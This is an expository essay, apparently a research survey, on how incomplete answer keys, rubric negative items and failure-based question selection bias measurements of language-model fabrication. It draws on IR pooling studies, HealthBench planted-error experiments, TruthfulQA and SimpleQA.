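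Condensed lists did well in earlier experiments that removed judgments at random. Sakai (2009), in *On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments*, instead reduced the number of pooled systems and pooled documents, which is closer to how real gaps arise. Under these conditions, the condensed versions of the scores were not necessarily better than the originals.

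The COVID-19 collection shows both errors. Three neural search systems outside the pool returned many unjudged documents, which researchers later had judged. *Bootstrapped nDCG Estimation in the Presence of Unjudged Documents* (Fröbe, Gienapp and colleagues, 2023) compares the systems' NDCG@10 scores under each rule with their scores after the extra judging. It also includes the best run from the event's first round, which had no unjudged documents in its top ten.

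| System | Share of top ten unjudged | Unjudged counted as irrelevant | Unjudged removed | After extra judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 22.4% | 0.652 | 0.772 | 0.735 |
| ColBERT | 17.2% | 0.680 | 0.770 | 0.734 |
| TAS-B | 41.0% | 0.481 | 0.705 | 0.555 |
| Best first-round run | 0% | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.679 |

The usual rule ranked ANCE below the best first-round run, although ANCE was better. Condensing ranked TAS-B above that same run, although TAS-B was much worse.

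Neither rule is better on every collection. In *Corpus Subsampling*, Fröbe, Parry and colleagues left out one research group at a time on several collections and compared the resulting rankings with those from the full keys, using a version of Kendall's tau that gives more weight to the top places. On ClueWeb12, a collection of about 700 million web pages, condensed lists agreed more closely with the full keys, scoring 0.939 against 0.895 for the usual rule. The usual rule agreed more closely on the earlier ClueWeb09, where it scored 0.930 and condensed lists scored 0.832.

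For fabrications, the key would probably understate C's error rate whether uncovered claims are counted as harmless or left out. Suppose that C's answers contain 100 claims, of which 12 are false. Leaving out uncovered claims only works if the key records true claims as well as false ones, because otherwise every remaining claim would be an error. So suppose the key also includes the claims that checkers found true in the answers from A and B, and that it covers 66 of C's 88 true claims and 3 of its 12 false ones. If uncovered claims count as harmless, C's measured error rate is 3%. If they are left out, it is 3 ÷ 69, or 4.3%. Both are far below the true 12%.

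Leaving claims out helps so little because true claims are more likely to recur, as when systems that give the right dose all give the same one but wrong doses can vary. The third option, a range, contains the true error rate. If all 31 uncovered claims were false, C's error rate would be 34%, so the range runs from 3% to 34%. This is too wide to show whether C is better or worse than a system with a rate of 10%.

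### When the ranking survives

As with a search key, gaps that affect every system equally don't change the ranking. If the key covered half of each system's fabrications, counts of 10, 8 and 12 would become 5, 4 and 6.

Unequal coverage also leaves the ranking correct if the true difference is large enough. For C to look worse than A, as it should, the list's coverage of C's errors has to exceed A's true error count divided by C's. If C made 12 fabrications and A made 10, coverage has to be above 0.83. If C made 50, it only has to be above 0.2. A poor list can therefore identify a terrible system, but ranking several good ones takes a list that covers their errors almost equally well.

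Search evaluators can roughly check whether coverage is equal by counting the unjudged documents in each run. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* advises that comparisons are stable on most measures if the runs have similar numbers of unjudged documents, especially if the numbers are small. When one run has many more than another, it recommends requiring a larger difference in scores before concluding that the systems differ. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) argues that a high share of unjudged documents is not a problem in itself. If half of the documents are unjudged in both runs, there is no reason to suspect a bias against either.

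Newcomers are not always disadvantaged. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) compared cheaper ways of choosing which documents to judge, using the 58 TREC-8 runs that the organisers had left out of the pool. The results followed much the same pattern as for the pooled runs, with no sign of a specific bias against the unpooled ones.

The share of unjudged documents still doesn't fully predict how much a system loses under the usual rule. In the COVID-19 comparison, TAS-B had nearly twice ANCE's share but lost slightly less (0.074 against 0.083), presumably because fewer of its unjudged documents were relevant.

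Comparisons can be much less reliable when none of the systems contributed to the pool. When Fröbe and colleagues compared left-out systems only with one another, the correlation under the usual rule fell to 0.302 on ClueWeb12 but was still 0.884 on Robust04, a collection of about half a million documents with a much deeper pool. A fabrication test that stays in use for a few years will end up in this position, because developers replace their models and people then compare the new ones with one another.

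Even the rough check is usually impossible with a list of fabrications. A search key records which documents the assessors read and found irrelevant, so anyone can count the ones they did not read. A list of errors doesn't normally record the claims that somebody checked and found true, so a claim missing from the list may be true or may be a fabrication that the list's author never saw.

Counting how many entries each system triggers doesn't help either. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models had invented. On that study's outputs, a key listing only these names would count 104 different inventions for every model, so the models would appear equally good however many other names each had invented. The key would cover a smaller share of the errors of the models that invented more names.

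### A pooled model can escape its own list

A search engine normally returns the same documents when the same query is run twice on a fixed collection, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so its answer can change each time. Coverage near 1 therefore applies only to the outputs the list's author read. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for the same birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. A list containing only the first date would have missed the other two.

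Suppose that four in ten of a model's fabrications recur on a second run and new ones replace the rest. System A still makes 10 fabrications, but only 4 of them are on the list. If the developer released an update between the two runs, fabrication would seem to have fallen by 60%, even if the update had changed nothing.

Rerunning the pooled systems makes the comparison with newcomers fairer. In the example, A's measured count falls from 10 to 4 and B's from 8 to about 3, level with C's 3. The bias towards C shrinks only because the list now misses most of every system's errors. Some bias remains, since C scores about the same as B but actually makes 50% more fabrications. The worst practice is to compare a newcomer's fresh answers with the pooled systems' scores on the answers used to write the key.

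*Importing Phantoms* (2025), another study of invented package names, repeated each request five times to reduce the effect of odd outputs. Repetition gives a better estimate of a model's true rate when a registry can identify every invented name. With a fixed list, it only gives a more precise estimate of c × e. An author can raise c by adding each run's errors to the list, which lowers the missing mass (the chance that the next error will be a new one). But if the author does this only for the pooled models, their coverage will rise faster than that of new models, and the bias will grow again.

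### Related models share mistakes

Coverage also depends on how closely a new system resembles the pooled ones. In search, runs from the same group often return many of the same documents, so Buckley and colleagues left out whole groups in their test. Models from one developer may likewise share training data and methods, and developers train small models on the outputs of larger ones. Such related models probably share more of their errors than unrelated models do.

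For models in general, the evidence from package names suggests limited overlap in their errors. Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024 and found 205,474 different invented names. Churilov, who repeated the experiment, reports that 81% of those names were each invented by only one model. If each of the others came from exactly two models, every 100 names would account for 119 appearances in the models' separate lists, 81 of them unique and 38 shared. A list built from fifteen of the models would then have covered, on average, about 32% of the names that the sixteenth invented.

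That figure is a minimum, because some names probably came from more than two models. It also counts each name once, however often a model repeated it. If the names that models invent most often are also the ones they share, a list would cover more of the invented names that users see. Even so, a new model with a coverage of 0.32 could invent three times as many names as a pooled model and still look slightly better.

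A list of one model's errors can make a related model look worse than an unrelated one that fabricates more. Suppose that D is a new version of A and makes 10 fabrications, 6 of which A also made. The list includes those 6 but only 3 of the unrelated C's, so D seems to fabricate twice as much as C, although it fabricates less. A company that writes a test from its own model's past errors may therefore put its next model at a disadvantage, while a test written from competitors' errors is likely to favour the company's model.

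### Rubrics carry both biases

A rubric with positive and negative items can underrate a newcomer for the first reason and overrate it for the second. Suppose that the points are what an author would award with full knowledge of the answer. Let G be the points that the newcomer deserves for good content and B the points that it deserves to lose for faults. If the rubric covers a share c₁ of the good content and a share c₂ of the faults, then

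true points = G − B

measured points = c₁G − c₂B

measured − true = (1 − c₂)B − (1 − c₁)G

The last line is the value of the missed faults minus the value of the missed good content. If the missed faults are worth more, the rubric overrates the newcomer.

Suppose a newcomer should earn 10 points for good content and lose 6 for faults, for a score of 4. The rubric covers 90% of the good content, because its author knew the right answer, but only 25% of the faults, so the newcomer gets 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 points. A pooled system has the same good content and only 3 points' worth of faults, all of which the rubric covers. It should score 7 but gets 9 − 3 = 6. The newcomer finishes 1.5 points ahead when it should be 3 points behind.

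The rubric can still be biased if it covers good content and faults equally. If it covered half of each, it would underrate the newcomer, giving it 5 − 3 = 2 points. The biases would cancel if the rubric covered 70% of the good content and half of the faults, but the same coverage would overrate a newcomer with more faults.

For factual questions, the rubric probably omits more faults than good content, because an expert can write down the right answer without seeing any system's output. For open-ended advice, it is harder to guess which the rubric omits more of, because an answer can be good in many ways that its writer didn't think of. If the rubric lists neither, a new system that adds a useful warning would get the same score as one that adds an invented study instead.

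## Where do negative rubric items come from, and how much do they miss?

A rubric can only deduct points for faults that its writer thought of or came across. To find them, some writers look only at the question, some compare a better answer with a worse one, and others have a model write a bad answer on purpose. This choice affects whose errors the rubric lists, and so which later systems are likely to make errors it misses.

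### Whose errors enter the list

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automatic judges pick the better of two answers. Its annotators wrote two to ten yes-or-no items for each of 1,147 tasks without seeing either answer, since people who have read the answers may shape the criteria to fit them. Two annotators worked independently on each task, and a senior reviewer kept only the items they agreed on. The annotators also had to infer unstated requirements, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

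A list like this doesn't draw on any system's errors, so systems tested later have no obvious advantage. But it probably catches only a small share of any system's fabrications. An annotator can foresee that a model might plan a tour without rest breaks, but is unlikely to foresee that it will invent a museum halfway along the route. Zhang and colleagues did spot-check some rubrics against models' answers afterwards, which may have given those models a small influence on the list.

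Language models can also write criteria from the question alone. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) asked a model to act as a doctor and write items with positive and negative points for a health conversation. The instructions already named the faults to punish, including unsafe advice, overconfidence and ignored warning signs. The model's rubrics matched doctors' rubrics poorly. They matched better when Dhole showed the model what doctors had written for similar questions, so the faults it listed came partly from earlier rubrics. Zhang and colleagues found that judges were 27 percentage points more accurate with the human rubrics than with model-written ones.

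*OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, derived criteria from pairs of answers instead. One task was to negate the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you". The preferred answer was "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one was "I did not hear from you". A model that saw both answers wrote several criteria, including that the answer should keep the meaning of the original sentence while negating it. For medical and scientific questions, the answers came from small open models in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Two reward models, which predict the answers people would prefer, picked the best and the worst. The researchers kept a pair's rubric only if a model using it chose the preferred answer.

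These lists therefore contain only errors that a few small models made and that helped to separate the worst answer from the best. If all the models invented a study, both answers in the pair would contain that error, so it would not produce a criterion. Liu and colleagues then trained a model on the results to write rubrics from the question alone, but its rubrics may still reflect the errors of the models whose answers shaped its training.

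The third approach is to search for faults that the current rubric would let through. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, call one step of their method "negative probing":

1. A model writes the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion in the rubric.
2. In a separate request, a model that sees only the question and this answer lists its concrete problems.
3. A further request turns the problems that the rubric doesn't already cover into new criteria.

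GPT-5.1 did all of this in the evaluation experiments, so the list contains errors that one model can make on purpose and then notice. Its accidental errors may be different, and it may not recognise them when it reviews the answer. The instructions also favour omissions over fabrications, because the first model is told to write vague, shallow and incomplete answers without obvious factual errors (unless the rubric would clearly miss them), and the reviewer reports problems as "missing components".

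Negative probing still helped more than any other step in the first round. It added about four criteria per rubric and raised the average correlation with expert-written rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388. But the correlation measures how similarly the two rubrics rank eight models' answers, so it can't show whether either rubric catches errors the experts had not listed.

### How a rubric loses its items on fabrication

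Tkachenko and colleagues also remove criteria, and their rules tend to remove items about fabrication. In one of their examples, the question comes from someone whose friend has eaten peanuts and has a swollen throat. An early step added an item that included "Does not invent or assume specific personal medical history", and the pruning step deleted it as "shallow", meaning that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy it. That is true of any item against fabrication, because an answer can avoid inventing anything by making no claims.

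The rule makes more sense for their rubrics than it would for HealthBench's. Their rubrics use only positive points, so an empty answer earns credit for avoiding fabrications. A negative item would only deduct points for fabrications, so an empty answer would gain nothing from it.

A second rule compares sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and deletes any criterion on which the stronger model's pass rate is more than 10 percentage points lower. Suppose the stronger model invents a study in one of its five answers, while the weaker model cites nothing in its three. A criterion against invented studies would have a pass rate of 80% for the stronger model and 100% for the weaker one, so the rule would delete it. The rule is meant to remove criteria that favour worse answers, but it can also remove criteria that catch errors better models make more often.

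In the peanut example, pruning raised the correlation with the doctors' rubric from 0.420 to 0.925. Tkachenko and colleagues argue that future answers are unlikely to contain some of the deleted flaws and that covering every conceivable failure is impractical. They want the fewest criteria that will separate good answers from bad ones. This is reasonable for ranking answers, but a rubric pruned this way is poorly suited to counting fabrications.

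### Planting one error in an answer

Farrow and colleagues measured how much finished rubrics miss on three medical benchmarks. For HealthBench, 262 doctors from 60 countries produced the conversations, and each conversation has its own handmade rubric. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks that doctors wrote about clinical work, such as weighing a diagnosis or drafting a note. LiveMedBench collects clinical cases from the internet, and models write its criteria from reference answers.

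OpenAI's o3 model answered each question. Two other models then decided which of the 13 error types could apply to the answer, since an answer that mentions no drug can't contain a wrong dose. If both agreed on a type, another model planted one error of that type without using the rubric, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged. A program checked that the edit was small. A wrong dose could change only a few words, and an invented source could add up to two sentences. Another model checked that the error was present, could affect the patient's care and read naturally. The researchers discarded any altered answer that failed these checks twice.

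In one pair, the original answer suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child with an ear infection, and the altered one suggested aspirin, which can cause a dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome in children. In another, the altered answer supported a correct statistic about hair transplants with an invented analysis of more than 15,000 cases, the same fault as in answer C of the dexamethasone example.

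A grader then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results as a paired AUROC. The name comes from the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. In the paired version, each answer competes only with its own altered copy:

paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

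An AUROC of 1 means that the original always scores higher, and 0.5 means that the scores do no better than a coin toss. An AUROC of 0.6 can mean that the original scores higher in 60 of 100 pairs and lower in 40, so the rubric often gives the wrong order. It can also mean that the original scores higher in 20 pairs and ties in 80, so the rubric usually shows no difference. The shares of higher, lower and tied scores are therefore worth reading alongside the AUROC.

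| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common outcome on all three benchmarks. On HealthBench Professional, nine out of ten planted errors left the score unchanged. Farrow and colleagues think this is probably partly because the benchmark has only 2.16 criteria per question on average, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench.

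The altered answer sometimes scored higher because graders are inconsistent. When the same model graded the HealthBench pairs again on another day, 13% of the results changed between a win, a tie and a loss. Some of the original answers' wins must also be due to chance. If chance is as likely to favour one version as the other, subtracting losses from wins gives a rough estimate of how often the error itself lowered the score. By this estimate, the rubrics caught about 20% of planted errors in HealthBench, 9% in LiveMedBench and 3% in HealthBench Professional.

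### What the experiment leaves open

Coverage could be higher for real errors than for planted ones, because rubric writers may list faults they have seen in models' answers, while a model asked to plant an error may choose one that no system has made. The averages also depend on the mix of errors. Of the 1,921 HealthBench pairs, 436 involved invented evidence and only 55 involved dangerous advice to wait instead of seeking care. With those two counts swapped, the average would have been much better.

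Nobody checked that the original answers were free of errors. If o3 had already invented a source, a rubric item that penalizes invented sources would deduct points from both versions, and the pair would tie even though the item worked. To save money, the researchers used only 500 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, and they could plant a valid error in 458 of those. The small sample matters less, since the 95% confidence interval for the HealthBench AUROC is narrow, from 0.571 to 0.628.

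The choice of models made some difference. The researchers had three graders score 2,039 HealthBench pairs in which a different model had planted the errors. The AUROC was 0.608 with GPT-4.1, 0.619 with GLM 5.2 and 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and ties were the most common outcome with each grader. For invented evidence, the AUROC was 0.540, 0.598 and 0.611. A better grader can find more fabrications with the same rubric, but it still misses most of them.

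Errors were also harder to detect in answers from better models. On HealthBench, unaltered answers from OpenBioLLM-70B scored 0.185 and those from o3 scored 0.607. With the same planting model and grader, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.664 for OpenBioLLM-70B's answers and 0.608 for o3's. Length is part of the reason, since o3's answers were more than twice as long and errors in longer answers went unnoticed more often. Farrow and colleagues estimate that length explains 35% to 43% of the differences between models, but they do not identify what explains the rest.

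The low coverage shows that coverage could differ widely between systems, but the experiment doesn't test whether rubrics favour newcomers.

### Which errors the rubrics caught

The averages hide large differences between types of error. The table gives the HealthBench results for eight of the 13.

| Planted error | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
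| Advises waiting when the patient needs care | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 0.846 |
| Recommends a treatment that contradicts the evidence | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 0.774 |
| Recommends a treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 0.761 |
| Leaves out a critical step | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 0.615 |
| Gives the wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% | 0.593 |
| Gives the wrong dose or schedule | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 0.541 |
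| Gives the wrong numerical threshold | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 0.518 |
| Cites an invented study, statistic or guideline | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 0.516 |

The original answer won most of its pairs for only the first three types. Of the five types not shown, four had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.68, and the fifth had only six pairs.

Rubric writers can anticipate the errors at the top of the table. If a patient has chest pain, a doctor will almost certainly write an item about getting urgent help, and an answer that advises waiting will fail it. That error changes something the rubric would check anyway. A wrong dose is caught only if an item gives the right dose or that particular wrong one. An invented study leaves all the correct content in place, so it doesn't change anything the rubric checks.

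Detection of invented evidence was close to chance on every benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.501 on LiveMedBench and 0.506 on HealthBench Professional. On HealthBench, invented evidence also raised the score more often than any other type with a reasonable number of pairs. This may be random variation, but an invented study could also earn points from a positive item that asks for evidence. In their instructions for writing criteria, Tkachenko and colleagues warn that if an item demands a specific number or citation that the question doesn't supply, a grader that checks only whether one is present will "reward hallucination" and penalise answers that admit the gap.

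To find out whether the planted errors mattered, Farrow and colleagues showed 117 HealthBench pairs to 12 reviewers: five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Each pair went to two reviewers, who judged separately whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They said it could in 80.3% of the 234 reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs.

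All the reviewers of wrong doses and wrong thresholds said yes, and these were among the errors that the rubrics handled worst, so the rubrics weren't just ignoring trivial changes. The case is weaker for invented evidence, where reviewers said yes in only half of their reviews and the two reviewers agreed on just two of the nine pairs. For the hair transplant answer, for example, a physiotherapist thought the invented analysis would change nothing because the answer already explained the risks and benefits well, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more willing to consent. Neither disputed that the source was invented, so a count of fabrications should include it either way.

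### Specific items and general items

A rubric writer can respond to a missed dose by adding an item about that dose or a broader one such as "the answer is medically accurate". Farrow and colleagues compared the two approaches using MedHallu, an existing set of medical questions, each with a correct answer and a false one. They tested three kinds of rubric on 490 of these answer pairs. The first was a list of 12 general items that they wrote and applied to every question. The second came from the OpenRubrics generator, which is instructed to write "universal principles". The third came from RubricHub, another automatic method, which produced nearly 29 items per question, most about particular facts. The table gives the paired AUROC for three graders, from least to most capable.

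| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 general items | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

With the general items, the result depended heavily on the grader. Judging whether an answer is medically accurate requires medical knowledge, which the weakest grader often lacked. On the hardest pairs, it scored the false answer above the correct one more often than the reverse. With RubricHub's items, the weakest grader did nearly as well as the strongest, because it only had to compare the answer with facts in the rubric.

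OpenRubrics did worse than the 12 general items when GPT-4.1 was the grader. The general items that directly addressed factual errors and unsupported claims did the most to distinguish between answers. Items about relevance and completeness contributed little. Criteria that help explain why people prefer one answer to another don't necessarily help a grader find false answers.

To check that the facts were responsible for RubricHub's good results, the researchers sorted its items for the 195 hardest pairs. About 79% were fact-checking items, which can be settled by looking something up. Without them, GPT-4.1's AUROC on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

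MedHallu is an unusually easy test for specific items, though. RubricHub had the research abstract behind each question, and the correct answer came from that abstract's conclusion. A small program that only tested whether the abstract supported each answer did nearly as well. The false answers also got the main point of the question wrong, so a list of correct facts could expose them, but it could not detect an invented study added to the end of a correct answer.

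HealthBench has both kinds of item, some written for one question and others shared by many. The AUROC was 0.61 for the specific items and 0.54 for the shared ones. The three pairs of graders also agreed more often on the specific items (88% to 91%) than on the shared ones (71% to 82%). Dhole found a similar pattern when asking models to choose between doctors' answers and deliberately bad ones. Rubrics written for the question worked best, and the broadest items produced many ties because both answers met them. However, the bad answers were easy to identify because a model had written them to satisfy criteria for unrelated questions.

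Specific items work better only when they happen to name the fact that is wrong, and adding more items barely helps. The AUROC was 0.573 for HealthBench questions with 2 to 6 criteria and 0.597 for those with 16 to 31. The longer rubrics produced fewer ties, but the original answer won only 68% of the pairs that were not tied, compared with 88% for the shortest rubrics. Many of the extra items had nothing to do with the planted error and gave the grader more chances to be inconsistent.

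### Adding an item for each type of error

Farrow and colleagues also tried to repair the rubrics by adding an item for each of their 13 error types. On a subset of HealthBench, the new items caught 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of the needless advice to seek urgent care and 61.8% of the treatment errors. The improvement for invented evidence is large, since HealthBench's own items had done little better than chance on it.

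But the researchers planted errors of the same types that the new items described, so the result is an optimistic estimate of how well such items would catch errors nobody had thought of. This objection is weaker for fabricated sources, because testers already know that models invent studies, and one broad item covers every invented study.

The more serious problem was that the grader often marked real evidence as fabricated, especially studies published after its training data ended. A grader that relies only on its training data can't distinguish these studies from ones that don't exist.

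These mistakes would affect newer models more, because they are more likely to know recent studies and so lose points for citing real sources. A general item with an out-of-date grader could therefore put newer models at a disadvantage, whereas a list of specific fabrications favours them. The two biases could cancel out, but nobody could tell from the scores whether they had. Letting the grader look up each source, as Farrow and colleagues tried in a separate test, addresses the cause but turns the item into a claim check.

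### What negative items are good for

Negative items have advantages over other methods. Dhole points out that a single overall score rarely shows why an answer is bad or how to improve the system. An item such as "recommends aspirin for a child" shows a developer what went wrong, and a doctor who disagrees with it can say so. Someone new to the test can read the whole list and judge whether it covers the right dangers.

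Model verdicts on rubric criteria are also fairly repeatable. Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5 mini apply the same criteria to the same answers eight times, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of the criteria. But on a subset of 367 criteria, the model agreed with experts only 72.5% of the time, compared with 64.0% for non-expert people.

A specific negative item may be the best tool available for catching a known and dangerous fault. In Farrow and colleagues' experiment, unsafe treatments were among the errors that the rubrics caught most often. A hospital that has seen a chatbot recommend aspirin for a child can check every later version for the same mistake. The item is still useful even though it came from one system's output, because the hospital wants to know whether that mistake has returned, not how often the new version fabricates.

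Most answers will pass a negative item that checks for a rare fault, so the item will rarely affect anyone's score, and a method that keeps only the items on which models differ may delete it. A tester who wants protection against rare but serious faults has to keep such items, even though they add nothing to the ranking until a system fails one.

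## What if the test questions were chosen because an earlier model failed them?

A test can favour newer models if its questions were chosen because an earlier model answered them badly, even if the answer key covers every error and the grader never makes a mistake. When the earlier model is compared with a newer one on these questions, it is at a disadvantage because its own failures determined what went into the test.

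### Two equally good models

Suppose that an old model and a new one each fabricate something in 20% of their answers. For each model, half of all prompts are easy, with a 10% chance of a fabrication, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Prompts that are hard for one model are no more likely than the rest to be hard for the other.

Suppose an old model and a new model each fabricate on an average of 20% of 1,000 prompts, but the prompts that are hard for one are not always hard for the other. A developer runs the old model once on all 1,000 and keeps the prompts on which it fabricates. On average, these are 50 of the 500 prompts that are easier for the old model and 150 of the 500 that are harder, so three quarters of the 200 test prompts are hard for it. When the developer runs the old model on the test prompts again, it fabricates on average on 5 of the 50 easier prompts and 45 of the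 150 harder ones, or 25% of the total. Only half of the 200 are hard for the new model, so its rate is still 20%, and it appears to fabricate one fifth less often than the old model.

The old model's rate on these prompts also fell from 100% to 25% between the two runs, although the model had not changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some of the failures in the first run happened by chance, and chance failures usually don't recur. Comparing the new model with the old model's original answers makes the bias much worse, as it does with a fixed list of fabrications. Here, that comparison would show an 80% improvement.

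The size of the bias depends on how much the chance of failure varies between prompts and on how similar the two models are. Let m be each model's average chance of failure, v the variance of that chance across prompts, and r the correlation between the two models' chances. A prompt enters the test in proportion to the old model's chance of failing it, which gives

old model's rate on a second run = m + v ÷ m

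new model's rate = m + r × v ÷ m

The table shows some results for an average failure rate of 20%.

| Chance of failure on easier and harder prompts | Correlation between the models | Old model, second run | New model | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 1 | 25% | 25% | none |
| 10% and 30% | 0.5 | 25% | 22.5% | 10% |
| 10% and 30% | 0 | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| 1% and 39% | 0.5 | 38% | 29% | 24% |
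| 1% and 39% | 0 | 38% | 20% | 47% |

If both models find the same prompts hard, the test is difficult but fair. The difficulty of each prompt is probably fairly highly correlated between successive models from one company, which would make the bias smaller than in the example above.

### Eighteen models as question-setters

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 language models, all much smaller than today's chatbots. They used four existing datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA contain multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Each model took a turn as the "adversary", the model whose failures decide which questions stay in the test. The filtering went like this:

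1. The researchers trained the adversary on a small part of a dataset and used it to turn every question into a set of numbers.
2. They trained many simple classifiers on those numbers, each with a different random part of the training data, and had them answer the test questions.
3. They removed the questions that a large enough share of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until there was little left to remove.

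They then scored separately trained versions of all 18 models on the remaining questions. Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for every kind of model. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none got above 45% after the strongest adversary filtered it.

The ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary. Some of this was noise, because all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on the hardest versions of MNLI and SNLI, so a few questions could move a model several places. But there was also a consistent bias against models based on the same pretrained model as the adversary. They almost always fell in the ranking, usually by several places, and never rose.

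Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in two datasets that people had written to fool particular models. ANLI, a harder version of the sentence task, used a model called RoBERTa-Large as the adversary in its second and third rounds of writing. Most models scored close to chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa-Large scored markedly below it. The researchers draw only cautious conclusions because they could check just two adversaries.

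Filtering also kept the most contentious questions. Five people had labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI, and the stronger the adversary, the less those people agreed about the items that remained. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A mislabelled question is very likely to survive this kind of filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 3% of the questions in a collection have a wrong answer in the key, and that the adversary never gives those wrong answers but gets 60% of the other questions right. In a test made up only of the questions it appeared to fail, about 7% will be mislabelled.

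The experiment is the clearest demonstration of the bias because it used every model both to select questions and to answer them. However, none of these datasets measures fabrication, and the models are old.

### TruthfulQA and SimpleQA

Two well-known tests of false statements selected questions in a similar way. One is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which has 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 after seeing which questions the model got wrong, but didn't test these on it.

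Their most surprising finding was that larger models were generally less truthful. Selection could have produced part of this result, since they had removed questions that the largest GPT-3 got right but had not done the same for the smaller versions. Lin and colleagues considered the possibility that their questions exploited some quirk of large models, such as trouble with odd wording, and made three checks:

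- They tested another family of models, GPT-Neo/J, which had played no part in the filtering. Its largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller.
- They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. On these questions, larger models did better.
- They paraphrased the original questions, which made little difference to the scores.

The GPT-Neo/J result is the most useful of the three because it shows that the trend did not depend on testing the model used to filter the questions. It doesn't show how much the filtering lowered GPT-3's own score. The two families were trained on similar text, so questions chosen because GPT-3 failed them could also be harder for GPT-Neo/J. Lin and colleagues warn that the test could overstate or understate how truthful a model is in real use.

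SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single right answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the work, all four models were versions of GPT-4. This filter is fairly mild. If each model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the question has a 59% chance of passing the filter. If each model has a 99% chance, the question's chance of passing falls to 4%.

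Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models as a "sanity check" on whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and GPT-4o got 38.2%, so the questions were hard for both. But these scores don't show how much the selection lowered GPT-4o's result. Claude scored lower partly because it declined to answer 35% of the questions, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. On the questions each model attempted, Claude was right more often, at 44.5% against 38.0%. Because the questions were selected against OpenAI's models, GPT-4o's higher share of correct answers overall is easier to believe than Claude's better record on attempted questions.

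Google researchers later produced *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question version (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025). They removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions asked about the founding of Colombian municipalities), balanced the topics, and corrected or removed questions with doubtful answers. They still selected questions based on model failures, but now used models from three companies: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When several questions relied on the same web page, they preferred one that all three models had answered wrongly. At the end, they discarded questions that all three had answered correctly.

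They did this last step to keep the test hard, because their corrections had made it easier. Their summary score combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. The corrections raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, and the last round of selection lowered it to 55.6.

The questions were chosen using one earlier model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the selection probably disadvantages new models from those three companies about equally. A model from another company may still have an advantage, because none of that company's earlier models were used to choose the questions.

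The clean-up also suggests that selecting questions that models fail raises the share with doubtful answers. Wei and colleagues had estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had real problems. After favouring questions that models failed, Haas and colleagues checked the remaining 1,218 for conflicting sources and removed 145, or 12%. Stricter checking may explain much of the difference, but we would also expect a difference if questions with doubtful answers are more likely to survive the selection.

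### Confidence on selected questions

Choosing questions that an earlier model failed can also make a model look overconfident. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the questions it answers with 80% confidence. Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI's models for their confidence on SimpleQA and concluded that the models overstate it, because it was consistently higher than their accuracy.

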